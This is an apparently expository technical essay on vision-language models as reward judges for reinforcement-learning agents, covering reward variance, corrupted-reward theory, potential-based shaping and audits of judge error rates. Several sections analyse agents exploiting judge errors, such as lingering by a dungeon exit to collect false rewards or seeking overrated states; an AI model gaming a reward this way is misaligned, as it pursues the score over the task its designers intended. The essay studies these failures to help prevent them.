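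Random scatter in a judge's scores can increase the variance of the reward without making it more useful. If a judge assigns 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, the rewards have a variance of 0.25, but every behaviour earns the same on average, so the objective is flat. This can't happen in the theorem, where each output has one fixed reward. When a judge's scores vary for the same output, only the variance across outputs of their average rewards matters.

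Multiplying all the rewards by a constant would fix compression if the gradients were exact, but when they are estimated from samples, it magnifies the sampling noise along with the signal. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling didn't change their results.

Their main experiment separates the effect of compression from the effect of inaccuracy. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used an existing reward model as a stand-in for the true reward so that they could measure accuracy exactly. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but little variance. After they put all the rewards on a common scale, the squeezed model had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained models.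 The trained models correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs.

The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward, whose variance was 0.26. After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and improvement in the true reward was 0.83, while the correlation for accuracy on the policy's own outputs was −0.28. The negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy hurts, because the comparison included only a few reward models and one of them was built to be accurate and slow. The best predictor was an average of variance and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.94.

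Accuracy mattered more as training went on. Policies trained on an imperfect reward model stopped improving on the true reward sooner than policies trained on the true reward directly, and they sometimes got worse. In another experiment with publicly available reward models, the model with the highest reward variance for every policy also produced the largest gains in its own reward. Those gains didn't carry over to the true reward because the model ranked outputs poorly.

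## Theory: errors that change which behaviour is best

When a judge labels every step, even rare random errors can change which behaviour earns the most reward, because the agent influences how many labels it collects.

Suppose an agent receives a true reward of 1 for reaching a dungeon's exit, which ends the episode. The judge checks after every step and never misses a success, but it wrongly rewards 2% of the other steps, so $J$ is 0.98. Episodes stop after 200 steps. Without discounting, an agent that never leaves receives 200 × 0.02 = 4 on average, while one that leaves at step 50 receives 1 + 49 × 0.02, or about 2. An agent receives the most, about 5 on average, by waiting beside the exit and leaving on the last step.

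More generally, if the agent could leave at step $k$ and the limit is $T$ steps, never leaving earns more whenever

$$\rho_+\,(T-k+1) > 1$$

In this example, a false-positive rate of 0.7% is enough to make never leaving earn more than leaving when rewards are not discounted. Discounting does not necessarily fix this. With $\gamma = 0.99$, never leaving still earns 1.73, against 1.39 for leaving. If there is no time limit, an agent beside the exit can take a reward of 1 now or stay and collect false rewards worth $\rho_+/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Staying is therefore better whenever the false-positive rate $\rho_+$ exceeds $1-\gamma$, which is 1% here.

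A designer who knows the false-positive rate can subtract it from every reward, so that never leaving has an expected return of zero. The other remedy is to make all episodes equally long. The robot tasks in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) always run for 280 or 500 steps and give a reward of 1 for every step at which the object is in place. In tasks like these, a constant false-positive rate gives every behaviour a similar bonus, so the agent gains nothing by delaying.

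Reward models trained on comparisons have the same problem in another form. The Bradley–Terry fit doesn't determine the zero point of the scores, so the designer has to choose it, and the choice matters when episodes vary in length. The agent gains by prolonging the episode if typical scores are positive, and by ending it early, perhaps by getting killed, if they are negative. Motif gives no reward for the lower half of its scores, so its agent never loses reward by staying alive. This still favours longer episodes, though the effect is probably mild in NetHack, where a player has to survive to make progress.

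### How distillation freezes errors

Distillation averages out random label errors only if the reward model gives similar observations similar scores. Suppose the judge with 10% false positives and 30% false negatives labels 1,000 different views of a closed drawer and 1,000 of an open one, once each. A reward model that averages across these views scores the closed drawer about 0.1 and the open drawer about 0.7, so opening it is clearly better.

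A reward model flexible enough to memorise every label gives a score of 1 to about 100 views of the closed drawer and about 700 views of the open drawer, and 0 to the rest. The average score is still 0.1 for the closed drawer and 0.7 for the open one, but an agent can choose which view to bring about. If it can maintain one of those 100 views of the closed drawer, it gets as much reward as it ever could by opening the drawer.

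The judge's errors were random, with a probability that depended only on whether the drawer was open. Once the reward model has memorised them, they depend on the exact image. The agent then faces systematic errors, and a positive $J$ no longer guarantees that the better behaviour earns more reward.

Comparison labels can make memorised errors larger. If an observation appears in only one comparison and the judge labels that comparison wrongly, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the mistaken gap between the two predicted rewards grows, so no finite gap minimises it. Only the network's limited flexibility or early stopping keeps the gap small. This matters for a data set like Motif's, in which few observations can appear more than once.

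Müller and Kudenko describe the effect of averaging across similar observations when the judge is biased. One of their VLMs tended to choose the second image in a pair. Because they drew the pairs at random, this bias favoured each image equally often, and the conflicting labels on similar pairs pulled the learned scores towards zero. Random ordering turned a systematic error into a random one but weakened the signal.

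Testing a reward model on verdicts held back from training, as SENSEI's designers did, helps catch memorisation. A memorised random error doesn't help predict new verdicts, so it raises the loss on the held-back set. But that loss is an average over many observations, so a model with a low loss can still make large errors on a few of them.

### Why the best-scoring state is usually overrated

A few large errors matter because training pushes the agent towards high scores. Suppose 1,000 states are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. The state with the highest score is then the one with the largest positive error, which is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above zero.

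Errors can make one of a group of equally good states score higher than a state that is truly better. The table gives the average error of the highest-scoring state in such a group, and the chance that an additional state, truly better by two standard deviations, outscores the whole group.

| Equally good states | Average error of the top scorer | Chance that the better state scores highest |
|---|---|---|
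| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations | 66% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 4% |

The reward model is equally accurate in every row. Only the number of states to choose from changes.

Exploration increases the number of kinds of state an agent sees. An agent that stays near its starting point might see ten, while one with an exploration bonus might see thousands, including many that look unlike anything the judge labelled. The designer adds the bonus to help the agent find good states, but it also leads the agent to the states that the reward model overrates most. The bonus for a state shrinks with repeated visits, but a fixed error in the reward model does not, so an overrated state can keep attracting the agent after it is no longer new.

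How errors add up also depends on what the agent does. A behaviour that passes through 200 different states collects 200 independent errors, which partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their total is only about 14 times that of a single error. If the agent instead spends 200 steps in the highest-scoring of 1,000 states, it collects the same error at every step, and the total is about 640 times the standard deviation of a single error. Fixed errors therefore favour behaviours that stay in one place or repeat themselves, unless the reward falls with repetition, as Motif's does.

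The effect is smaller in real reward models than this calculation suggests. Similar observations tend to have similar errors, so 1,000 states may provide only a few dozen independent chances for a large error. The agent also has to reach an overrated state often enough for training to reinforce it, and it may never find an isolated one. Correlated errors are easier to find because they cover a whole region, such as every view in which the gripper hides the drawer handle.

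### What an agent can't learn from corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines whether a smarter agent could work out which rewards to distrust. In its model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a fixed corruption function determines the reward the agent observes there. A reward model with fixed errors fits this description well. The paper measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than one that knew the true rewards from the start.

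They first show that no agent can do well in every case without some assumption about the corruption. For every possible world there is a mirror world in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half of the largest possible regret.

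Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. The robot could treat the shower's reward as false and bake cakes instead, but the rewards alone are equally consistent with the shower's reward being genuine and the cakes' reward being false.

This result allows any corruption at all, which is very pessimistic. Their central result is more surprising because it assumes that corruption is rare and the environment is easy. The agent can reach every state and stay there, most states have a fairly high true reward, and only a few states are corrupt. They examined two idealised agents, one that maximises the reward it observes and one that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. For both agents, there are sets of possible worlds in which the long-run regret per step reaches

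$$1-\frac{1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of states that could be corrupt. With 1,000 such states, the agent misses 0.999 of a possible 1 at every step.

Two corrupt states are enough to produce this. Once the agent has seen every state, it settles on one. In another world with the same observed rewards, that state is truly the worst, and the state that looks worst is truly the best. The second agent does no better than the first, because its evidence can't distinguish the two worlds. More experience doesn't help, although it eventually overcomes random errors when $J$ is positive and each attempt gets one label.

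This worst-case result shows that such worlds exist, but not that they are common. A real reward model's largest errors may not fall on the states where they would do the most damage. Still, the result means that errors aren't necessarily harmless just because they are rare.

Everitt and colleagues say the difficulty arises because an agent normally learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If that reward is inflated, the agent never sees evidence against it. They prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can also observe each state's reward from other states. At least one of the states it observes from must be known to be reliable, or it must observe from more than $2q$ states if up to $q$ of them give corrupt readings. In the second case, a majority vote gives the true reward.

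SENSEI takes a small step in this direction by judging each pair from two camera angles. If one angle may mislead the judge, comparing two can reveal a disagreement, but resolving it requires a third.

Another partial remedy is to optimise less hard. Everitt and colleagues discuss quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among high-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. In the example with 1,000 equally good states, picking at random from the top 10% lowers the average error from 3.2 standard deviations to about 1.75. But when the top-scoring option really is the best, the agent gives up some true reward. Everitt and colleagues find that quantilisation may help when states with high reward greatly outnumber the corrupt ones.

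### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

The selection effect concerns states that score too high. Huang and colleagues argue more generally that false positives harm learning more than false negatives do. They consider tasks where the only true reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and a vision-language model adds rewards for following written instructions along the way.

To explain why such rewards help at all, they treat training as a random walk through the policy network's parameters when nearly every attempt receives no reward. The time needed to travel a distance $D$ grows as $D^2$. If instructions divide the route into shorter legs of lengths $d_1, d_2, \dots$, the total time grows as $d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots$, which is smaller if the legs add up to $D$. Splitting the route into 96 equal legs would divide the total time by 96.

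The assumption that the legs add up to $D$ is strong, because it requires the intermediate policies to lie nearly on a straight line between the first policy and the last. If the legs are at right angles to each other, their squares add up to $D^2$ by Pythagoras's theorem, and the saving disappears. In a space with millions of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to right angles. The calculation also gives the time needed to move a distance $D$ from the start in any direction, which is much shorter than the time needed to reach a particular target. Rewards for intermediate steps often do help, but this proof doesn't establish by how much.

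The case against false positives builds on *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021). The paper studies agents that receive a heuristic, $h(s)$, which is a guess at how much reward the agent can still collect from state $s$ if it acts as well as possible. The true value is $V^*(s)$. In Huang and colleagues' tasks, $V^*(s)$ is $\gamma$ raised to the number of steps left to the goal, so it is 0.90 for an agent ten steps away when $\gamma = 0.99$.

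Huang and colleagues' first premise is that the VLM's reward works as such a heuristic. If every successful route must follow the instructions, an agent whose behaviour matches them well should be closer to the goal, so $V^*$ should be higher where the reward is higher.

They then connect the VLM's errors to errors in the heuristic. If the VLM rewards an instruction the agent hasn't carried out, the agent will have to go back and do it, so the goal is further away than the reward indicates and $h$ is too high. If the VLM misses a success, $h$ is too low. However, a false positive doesn't always make $h$ too high. Their definition counts any positive reward for an unfulfilled instruction as a false positive, but a reward of 0.1 at a state worth 0.90 is still an underestimate.

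The next premise is a condition they call pessimism:

$$\max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] \Big) \ge h(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The condition requires that the heuristic's value for a state never exceed the most the agent could get by taking one step and then receiving the heuristic's value for the next state. Suppose a dead end has a heuristic value of 0.9 and every neighbouring state has 0.5. One step from the dead end gives at most 0.495, which is less than 0.9, so the condition fails. Huang and colleagues prove that a single overestimate breaks the condition if the values of the following states are not too high.

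They take the condition to mean essentially that $h$ never exceeds $V^*$, and conclude that false negatives preserve it. A pessimistic heuristic does never exceed $V^*$, but the converse is false. For example, the judge may correctly value one state at 0.9 but miss the agent's progress in every state that follows, giving each of them 0. One step from the first state then yields 0, which is less than 0.9, so the false negatives have broken the condition.

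The last premise is a bound on the damage. Cheng and colleagues' method pays the agent a mixture of true reward and heuristic, and shortens its planning horizon by lowering the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\lambda\gamma$. The mixing coefficient $\lambda$ runs from 0, for complete reliance on the heuristic, to 1, for none. They split the agent's loss of true return into regret, which comes from imperfect learning, and bias, which comes from relying on the heuristic. They show that the bias is at most

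$$(1-\lambda)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\Big[\sum_{t\ge 1}(\lambda\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\Big[\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]\right)$$

The first sum measures how much the heuristic underrates states along the best policy's path. The second measures how much it overrates states along the path the agent takes, compared with $\tilde V^*$, their best possible value under the mixed reward. A pessimistic heuristic makes the second sum zero or negative, so only the first remains. Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives increase the bias "without an upper bound", while false negatives leave its bound in place. They add that the agent may seek out overrated states, which would increase the second sum further.

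The bound does contain an asymmetry in favour of false negatives. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, an error of the same size at every step counts about twice in the first sum, which discounts heavily, but up to 100 times in the second. However, false negatives that miss the agent's progress along the best path lower $h$ there and make the first sum larger. Cheng and colleagues say that a good heuristic should be high on the states along that path.

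The claim that there is no upper bound is also too strong. Cheng and colleagues prove that if $h$ is within $\epsilon$ of $V^*$ everywhere, after adding any constant, the bias is at most

$$\frac{(1-\lambda\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon$$

For the same settings, this bound is about 2,550 times $\epsilon$, which is finite but too loose to be informative. The true return in these tasks is never more than 1, so the agent can't lose more than 1 in any case. In the appendix, Huang and colleagues make the weaker claim that the overestimation error has no closed-form upper bound, and say that they show this only briefly.

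Even a correct comparison of bounds wouldn't settle the question, because a higher upper bound on the loss doesn't mean a larger loss. A false positive in a room the agent can't enter, for example, breaks the pessimism condition but causes no loss. Cheng and colleagues also prove that adding a constant to the heuristic doesn't change the bias, so a heuristic equal to $V^* + 1$ has zero bias even though it overrates every state and breaks the condition everywhere. This is consistent with the example of the dungeon exit because, in their setting, the agent keeps receiving the constant after it reaches the goal.

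The bound also doesn't strictly apply to Huang and colleagues' algorithm. Cheng and colleagues' proof depends on lowering the discount factor when the heuristic is added, but Huang and colleagues add the VLM's reward and keep the full discount factor. With the full discount factor, even a perfect heuristic can mislead the agent. For example, if the agent gets a reward of about 0.5 for every step it stands next to the goal, and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and ending the episode, it does better by standing still. The reward models that Huang and colleagues tested limit this problem by moving to the next instruction once the rewards for the current one add up to 2.

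A simpler comparison supports a more limited version of that conclusion. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,001 states with true rewards evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the reward model is right about all but one. If the error is a false negative that gives the best state a score of 0, the agent chooses the second-best state and loses 0.001 in reward. If it is a false positive that gives the worst state a score above 1, the agent chooses that state and loses 1. A false negative can only make the agent pass over the affected state, whereas a false positive can make it choose any state, including the worst.

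False negatives can do as much harm as false positives when good alternatives are scarce. If only one of the 1,001 states has any true reward, an agent that misses it loses as much as it would from the worst false positive. Tasks with sparse rewards are often like this, although an agent can still learn from the successes a judge recognises if the judge misses only some of them at random. How much worse false positives are therefore depends on how many good options remain, how long the agent can keep collecting the false reward, and whether the false negatives are random or systematic.

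### Shaping that preserves the best behaviour

All of these problems arise when the agent receives the judge's score directly as a reward. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that there is a way to add arbitrary advice to a reward without changing which policies are best. The method, potential-based shaping, pays for changes in the score. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and when the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, adds

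$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the true reward. The potential can be the judge's score for the state.

To see why this works, add up the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second, after discounting, contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and its last term cancels the first term of the step before. The same happens at every step, which leaves only the two ends:

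$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022), a paper on the mathematics of reward functions, uses this sum to prove the result. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't depend on the policy. The final term shrinks to zero if episodes never end, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the potential is bounded. Shaping then changes every policy's return from a given start state by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

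The same holds for individual actions. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the relation

$$Q'^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best return the agent can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q'^*$ is the same quantity with shaping. Shaping subtracts the same number from every action available in a state, so the best action remains the best.

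This derivation holds even if the potential is inaccurate. Suppose the judge overrates one view of the closed drawer, scoring it 0.9 while the surrounding views get 0.2. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 0.7 when it reaches that view and loses 0.7 when it leaves. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it also loses 0.009 for every step it stays. The error may attract the agent at first, but it can't make staying there the best policy.

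*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common claim that going round in a circle generates no shaping reward. Some steps in the circle may have positive shaping rewards, but these can't make the circle as a whole advantageous relative to the original objective. For example, when $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that stays in a state with a potential of −1 receives a shaping reward of 0.01 per step, but these rewards only offset the penalty for entering the state.

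For tasks with episodes that end, the guarantee holds only if the designer sets the potential of every terminal state to zero. Potential-based shaping gives the agent credit when it arrives at a state and takes the credit back at the next step. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the last state of an episode has no next step, so the agent would keep the credit.

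This is easy to overlook when a time limit ends the episode. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that training often splits exploration into fixed-length episodes, which can end in states with any potential. An agent looking at the overrated view of the drawer when time runs out would keep $0.9\gamma^T$. After 200 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$ this is only 0.12, but without discounting it is 0.9, nearly as much as a goal reward of 1. The paper's method deliberately leaves these final potentials in place, giving up the guarantee to get a stronger effect on learning speed.

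Under this condition, shaping also solves the dungeon exit problem. If the judge's scores enter only as potentials, an agent that waits for 200 steps earns a total of $-\Phi(s_0)$, and one that leaves at step 50 earns the discounted goal reward minus $\Phi(s_0)$, so the agent gains nothing by staying to collect more scores. According to Müller and Kudenko, the guarantee also holds when the potential changes during training, so a designer can retrain the reward model on new labels.

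No other way of adding a judge's score offers the same protection in general. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* states with its qualifications. Added rewards that depend on transitions between states are guaranteed to preserve the best policies, whatever the environment and the true reward, only if they have the potential-based form, apart from the usual freedom to rescale the reward.

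The guarantee doesn't cover how fast an agent learns. A potential that rises towards the goal can guide the agent there, but one that rises towards a dead end can delay it for a long time before it learns that the extra reward doesn't last. Müller and Kudenko accept this risk and use small VLMs with less accurate labels, because a wrong label can slow learning but can't change the best policy.

Even an accurate potential may not help. Cheng and colleagues note that if the potential were exactly $V^*$, the agent could act well by looking only one step ahead, but a standard learning algorithm would still estimate the long-run consequences of every action. In their simulated robot tasks, a standard algorithm learned more slowly with shaping than without it, which they attribute partly to the change in reward scale.

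The scale of the potential can also discourage an agent from reaching the goal. Because the goal's potential is zero, the reward for the last step is the goal reward minus the potential of the state before it. If that state has a potential of 1.5 and the goal reward is 1, the agent receives −0.5 for finishing. Finishing is still the best policy, since waiting only postpones this subtraction, but a partly trained agent may learn to avoid the goal. Müller and Kudenko cap the potential at 0.9 so that the reward for finishing is always at least 0.1.

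The more serious limitation for exploring agents is that shaping preserves the optimal policies of whatever reward it is added to. If the environment correctly rewards finishing the task, errors in the judge's scores can't change which policies are optimal. But an agent that explores without a task has a base reward of zero. Every policy then has the same shaped return, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so every policy is optimal and the judge's scores have no lasting influence. A designer who wants the scores to determine what the agent should do has to reward the agent for the score itself, and then the judge's errors can again change which behaviour is best.

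## Audits: how often judges of observations are wrong

The harm a judge does depends on how often it errs in each direction and whether its errors recur. Researchers can measure this without training an agent. In an audit, they give the judge a fixed set of observations with trusted labels, called reference labels, and count its errors.

### Did the attempt succeed?

*OSCAR* (2026) describes a model that generates videos of robots acting, and uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether the robot in each video succeeds. To check the judge, the researchers gave it 100 videos of real robots, which people had labelled as 50 successes and 50 failures. GPT-5 received the instruction and 32 frames from each video, and it matched the human label on 78 of them. It approved 5 of the failures and rejected 17 of the successes, so its false-positive rate was 10%, its false-negative rate 34% and its signal factor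 $J$ 0.56. These error rates are close to those of the judge in the earlier examples with a 10% false-positive rate and a 30% false-negative rate.

The judge in *VLAW* did worse in both directions. It is a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an open model, which the researchers fine-tuned on their own robot's attempts because it wasn't accurate enough to begin with. They labelled 40 attempts by hand and compared the labels with the judge's plain yes-or-no answers:

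| | Judge answered yes | Judge answered no |
|---|---|---|
| 22 real successes | 15 | 7 |
| 18 real failures | 8 | 10 |

The false-positive rate is 44%, the false-negative rate 32% and $J$ only 0.24. The researchers found the judge's answers too optimistic, but it approved 23 attempts when 22 had succeeded, so its main problem was approving the wrong ones. The sample is also small, which leaves $J$ with a standard error of about 0.15. By the rule of thumb used earlier, we can't rule out from this audit that the judge's answers carry no signal.

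*VLAW* reports that its 0.8 threshold for the probability of "yes" cut false positives substantially, though a threshold cannot filter out failures that the judge confidently approves. A stricter threshold raises $J$ only if the false-positive rate falls by more than the share of successes recognised does. For example, if it left 2 false positives and 12 true ones, $J$ would rise to 0.43. With 2 and 8 it would be 0.25, hardly better than before. Even in the second case, the stricter threshold may suit *VLAW*, which generates 500 simulated attempts per task and trains the robot to imitate the accepted ones, because a rejected success wastes one simulation but an accepted failure gives the robot a bad example.

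A larger audit found that errors depend heavily on what the judge has to see. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them recorded in the real world. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge recognises. This equals $(1+J)/2$, so 0.5 means no signal. Judges scored close to perfect when an object's visible motion settled the outcome, and close to chance when the outcome depended on whether two things had made contact. On contact-heavy assembly tasks, no model scored above 0.60, which means a $J$ of at most 0.2. By the earlier calculation for behaviours that succeed about half the time, a judge with $J = 0.2$ requires about 25 times as much data as a perfect one.

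A gripper holding a block can look almost the same as one hovering in front of it. This matters for exploring robots because touching, gripping and pressing are much of what designers want them to discover.

Fine-tuning a judge on robot data does not always help. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 VLMs on 2,831 robot episodes, and its own two fine-tuned models came first and fourth, ahead of much larger models. In *FailBench*, models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than the models they were fine-tuned from, and worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. The results may differ because *RoboReward*'s models were trained on the same kind of failure they were tested on. *RoboReward* made many of its failures from successful episodes, by pairing a video with the wrong instruction or cutting it short. It used the same process for its training and test examples, although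 people verified the test set.

### Which image is better?

Systems like SENSEI need a judge that can compare two images. Müller and Kudenko audited two small VLMs on seven simulated robot tasks. For each task, they took 100 images from successful runs by expert policies and had the VLM compare every ordered pair, including each image with itself, for 10,000 comparisons. For the reference labels, they counted an image as better if the object was closer to its goal position or, when those distances were equal, if the gripper was closer to the object. Always choosing the first image would be right 49.5% of the time.

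| Task | Judge | Accuracy | Chose the second image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | Ovis2 | 59.4% | 81% |
| Open window | Ovis2 | 54.7% | 94% |
| Open door | Ovis2 | 48.5% | 89% |
| Open drawer | Ovis2 | 47.7% | 93% |
| Flip light switch | Qwen3-VL | 60.4% | 56% |
| Turn on burner | Qwen3-VL | 70.2% | 41% |
| Open microwave | Qwen3-VL | 75.3% | 40% |

Accuracy excludes comparisons in which the judge expressed no preference. The 10,000 comparisons also provide less evidence than they seem to, because each set reuses 100 images from two to four runs.

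Ovis2 was biased towards the second image, which it should have chosen only about half the time. When it did choose the first of two different images, its accuracy differed greatly between tasks. The published counts imply that it was right at least 90% of the time on the window task but at most 40% of the time on the drawer task.

A designer might therefore keep only the pairs for which the judge picks the same image in both orders. By the same counts, this would keep at most 13% of the window pairs, and at least 90% of those verdicts would be correct. It would keep at most 11% of the drawer pairs, and at least 60% of those verdicts would be wrong. The judge would be about equally inconsistent on the two tasks, so the designer couldn't use consistency to decide which set of labels to trust.

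The same problem affects SENSEI's check with two camera angles, where the verdicts from both angles matched on 139,409 of 200,000 pairs (69.7%). Sancaktar and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo for the right-hand view and GPT-4o for the left-hand one, so some disagreements may come from the difference in models rather than the angle. The hand-written judge had selected the pairs for contrast, so agreement on random pairs could well be lower.

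To turn agreement into accuracy, one has to assume something about how the errors are related. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and each view independently leads to the right one with probability $p$. The views then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If the judge is better than chance, an agreement rate of 69.7% gives a $p$ of about 0.81, and about 95% of the shared verdicts would be correct. But the two models are closely related and received the same prompt. If both were biased towards an outstretched arm, they would agree on wrong verdicts. A bias like Ovis2's could also make them agree if both saw the images in the same order.

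Without independence, the agreement rate mainly sets an upper limit on average accuracy across the two views. When two verdicts differ, at most one is right, so the average can't be higher than 69.7% plus half of the remaining 30.3%, or about 85%. It could be as low as 15%.

*VLM-AR3L* (2026) chose a judge by testing several VLMs on 100 image pairs for each of its tasks, which include robot manipulation and the video game Minecraft. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored above 70% on every task. Some small open models did very well on particular tasks but not on all of them. Phi-3.5-Vision, for example, reached 90% on milking a cow and on shearing a sheep. These figures measure agreement with "pseudo" labels, which stood in for human judgements. With 100 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of nearly five points, so the highest score probably overstates that judge's accuracy a little.

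### Similarity scores and altered instructions

Random pairs may not reveal what a judge responds to. Huang and colleagues tested this for similarity scores by taking recordings that matched their instructions and spoiling the match. The recordings came from Montezuma's Revenge, Crafter (a two-dimensional survival game) and Minigrid, where the agent has to touch objects in a given order.

Researchers reversed the frames of some recordings, so that climbing down a ladder became climbing up it. They negated some instructions, turning "do" into "do not do" or "avoid". They also joined two recordings and their two instructions, then swapped the order in only the recording or only the instruction, or removed half of one. The altered pairs of recordings and instructions still got high scores in all three environments.

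The researchers name two failures. "State entanglement" means that the score depends on shared words and images but not on the state that the actions lead to. For example, a reversed recording contains the same frames as the original but ends where the original began. "Composition insensitivity" means that the score doesn't depend on whether all the parts of a task happened, or in what order. In their example, a safety rule requires turning off a machine before doing maintenance on it, but an agent could get a high score for doing the maintenance first.

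Some of these alterations are better tests than others. If the recording shows two sub-tasks and the instruction has been cut to the first, a high score is reasonable because the agent did complete that sub-task. Negation is a fair test of understanding, but the written walkthroughs that guide these agents consist mostly of positive commands, so failing it may rarely cause a false reward. One of the two reward models they studied receives only the current frame, so it can't detect a change in order. Cutting the recording short is the most relevant test, because an agent that has done half a task produces the same mismatch.

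The failures persisted even though the researchers had fine-tuned the models on expert recordings and included similar altered pairs as negative examples. Their test compares similarity scores, so it shows that the weakness exists but doesn't measure how often an agent would trigger it.

### Labelling video-game frames

In *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) had several VLMs label 5,500 frames, about four and a half minutes, of the racing game Trackmania. The VLMs received five frames at a time, covering a quarter of a second, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 that the car was in the middle of the road, moving forward or hitting a barrier. One person supplied the reference labels by pressing the space bar while watching a replay at half speed. A reaction delay of a quarter of a second would shift those labels by two or three frames, which matters because some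 collisions last only a few frames.

The researchers rely mainly on the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of yes verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the judge finds. It is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.4 had the best average. Its published precision, recall and accuracy imply the error rates in this table:

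| Question | Frames where the answer is yes | F1 | False positives | False negatives | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road? | 55% | 81 | 19% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Moving forward? | 87% | 93 | 93% | under 1% | 0.06 |
| Hitting a barrier? | 11% | 70 | 9% | 8% | 0.83 |

The question of whether the car is moving forward has the highest F1 score but gives the least useful reward. The car moves forward in 87% of frames, so a judge that always answers yes gets an F1 score of 93. Another model, Nemotron2-12B, answered yes almost every time and scored 93.1. The barrier question has the lowest F1 score but by far the highest $J$. Its precision is low because collisions are rare, and 43% of the frames that ChatGPT-5.4 flagged contained no collision.

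Accuracy can mislead in the opposite case. Nemotron3-Omni was right about barriers in 88.7% of frames while finding only 0.2% of the collisions.

Image resolution mattered most for small details. Reducing the frames from 512 to 128 pixels lowered ChatGPT-5.4's F1 score for barriers from 70 to 31 and the share of collisions it found from 92% to 24%. Nemotron2-12B improved from 21 to 43 with the same change, so higher resolution doesn't help every model. Asking all three questions in one prompt saved tokens, the units of text and image data that models process, but generally lowered F1. Longer sequences of frames also generally lowered F1, probably because the right answer can change partway through.

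Schmid and Frosio also used the human labels to fit a simple formula that combines a model's answers to all three questions, since a car hitting a barrier is rarely in the middle of the road. This raised Nemotron3-Omni's barrier score from 0.4 to 67. Its answers evidently contained information about collisions that its direct verdicts did not show.

Results in one game didn't carry over to another. In Wreckfest, a demolition derby seen from inside the car, ChatGPT-5.4 had F1 scores of 38 for the middle of the road and 16 for barriers. F1 depends on how common each event is, so the drop can't be converted directly into error rates. But some mistakes were clearly systematic. Nemotron2-12B, for example, treated a permanent "critical damage" warning on the screen as evidence that the car had just hit the barrier.

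### From fixed observations to a learning agent

A learning agent produces different observations from those in an audit, with a different mix of successes and failures, so the share of its rewards that are false can change even if the judge's error rates stay the same. One of Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned models had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97 on test recordings from Crafter. (These two figures need some caution, because they would give an F1 score of 0.98, but the score reported with them is 0.85.) If half of the test pairs were true matches, the false-positive rate was about 2%. With the same error rates, about two-thirds of an agent's rewards would be false if it had fulfilled the instruction in only 1% of the observations judged.

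Error rates can also change when the observations differ from those in the test. *OSCAR* tested GPT-5 on real videos but uses it on generated ones, which may contain distortions that no real video has. Müller and Kudenko's images come from expert runs, whereas a beginner may knock the object over or block the camera. Huang and colleagues blame such unfamiliar observations for the poor performance of agents trained on their rewards, even where precision on the test recordings was 0.98.

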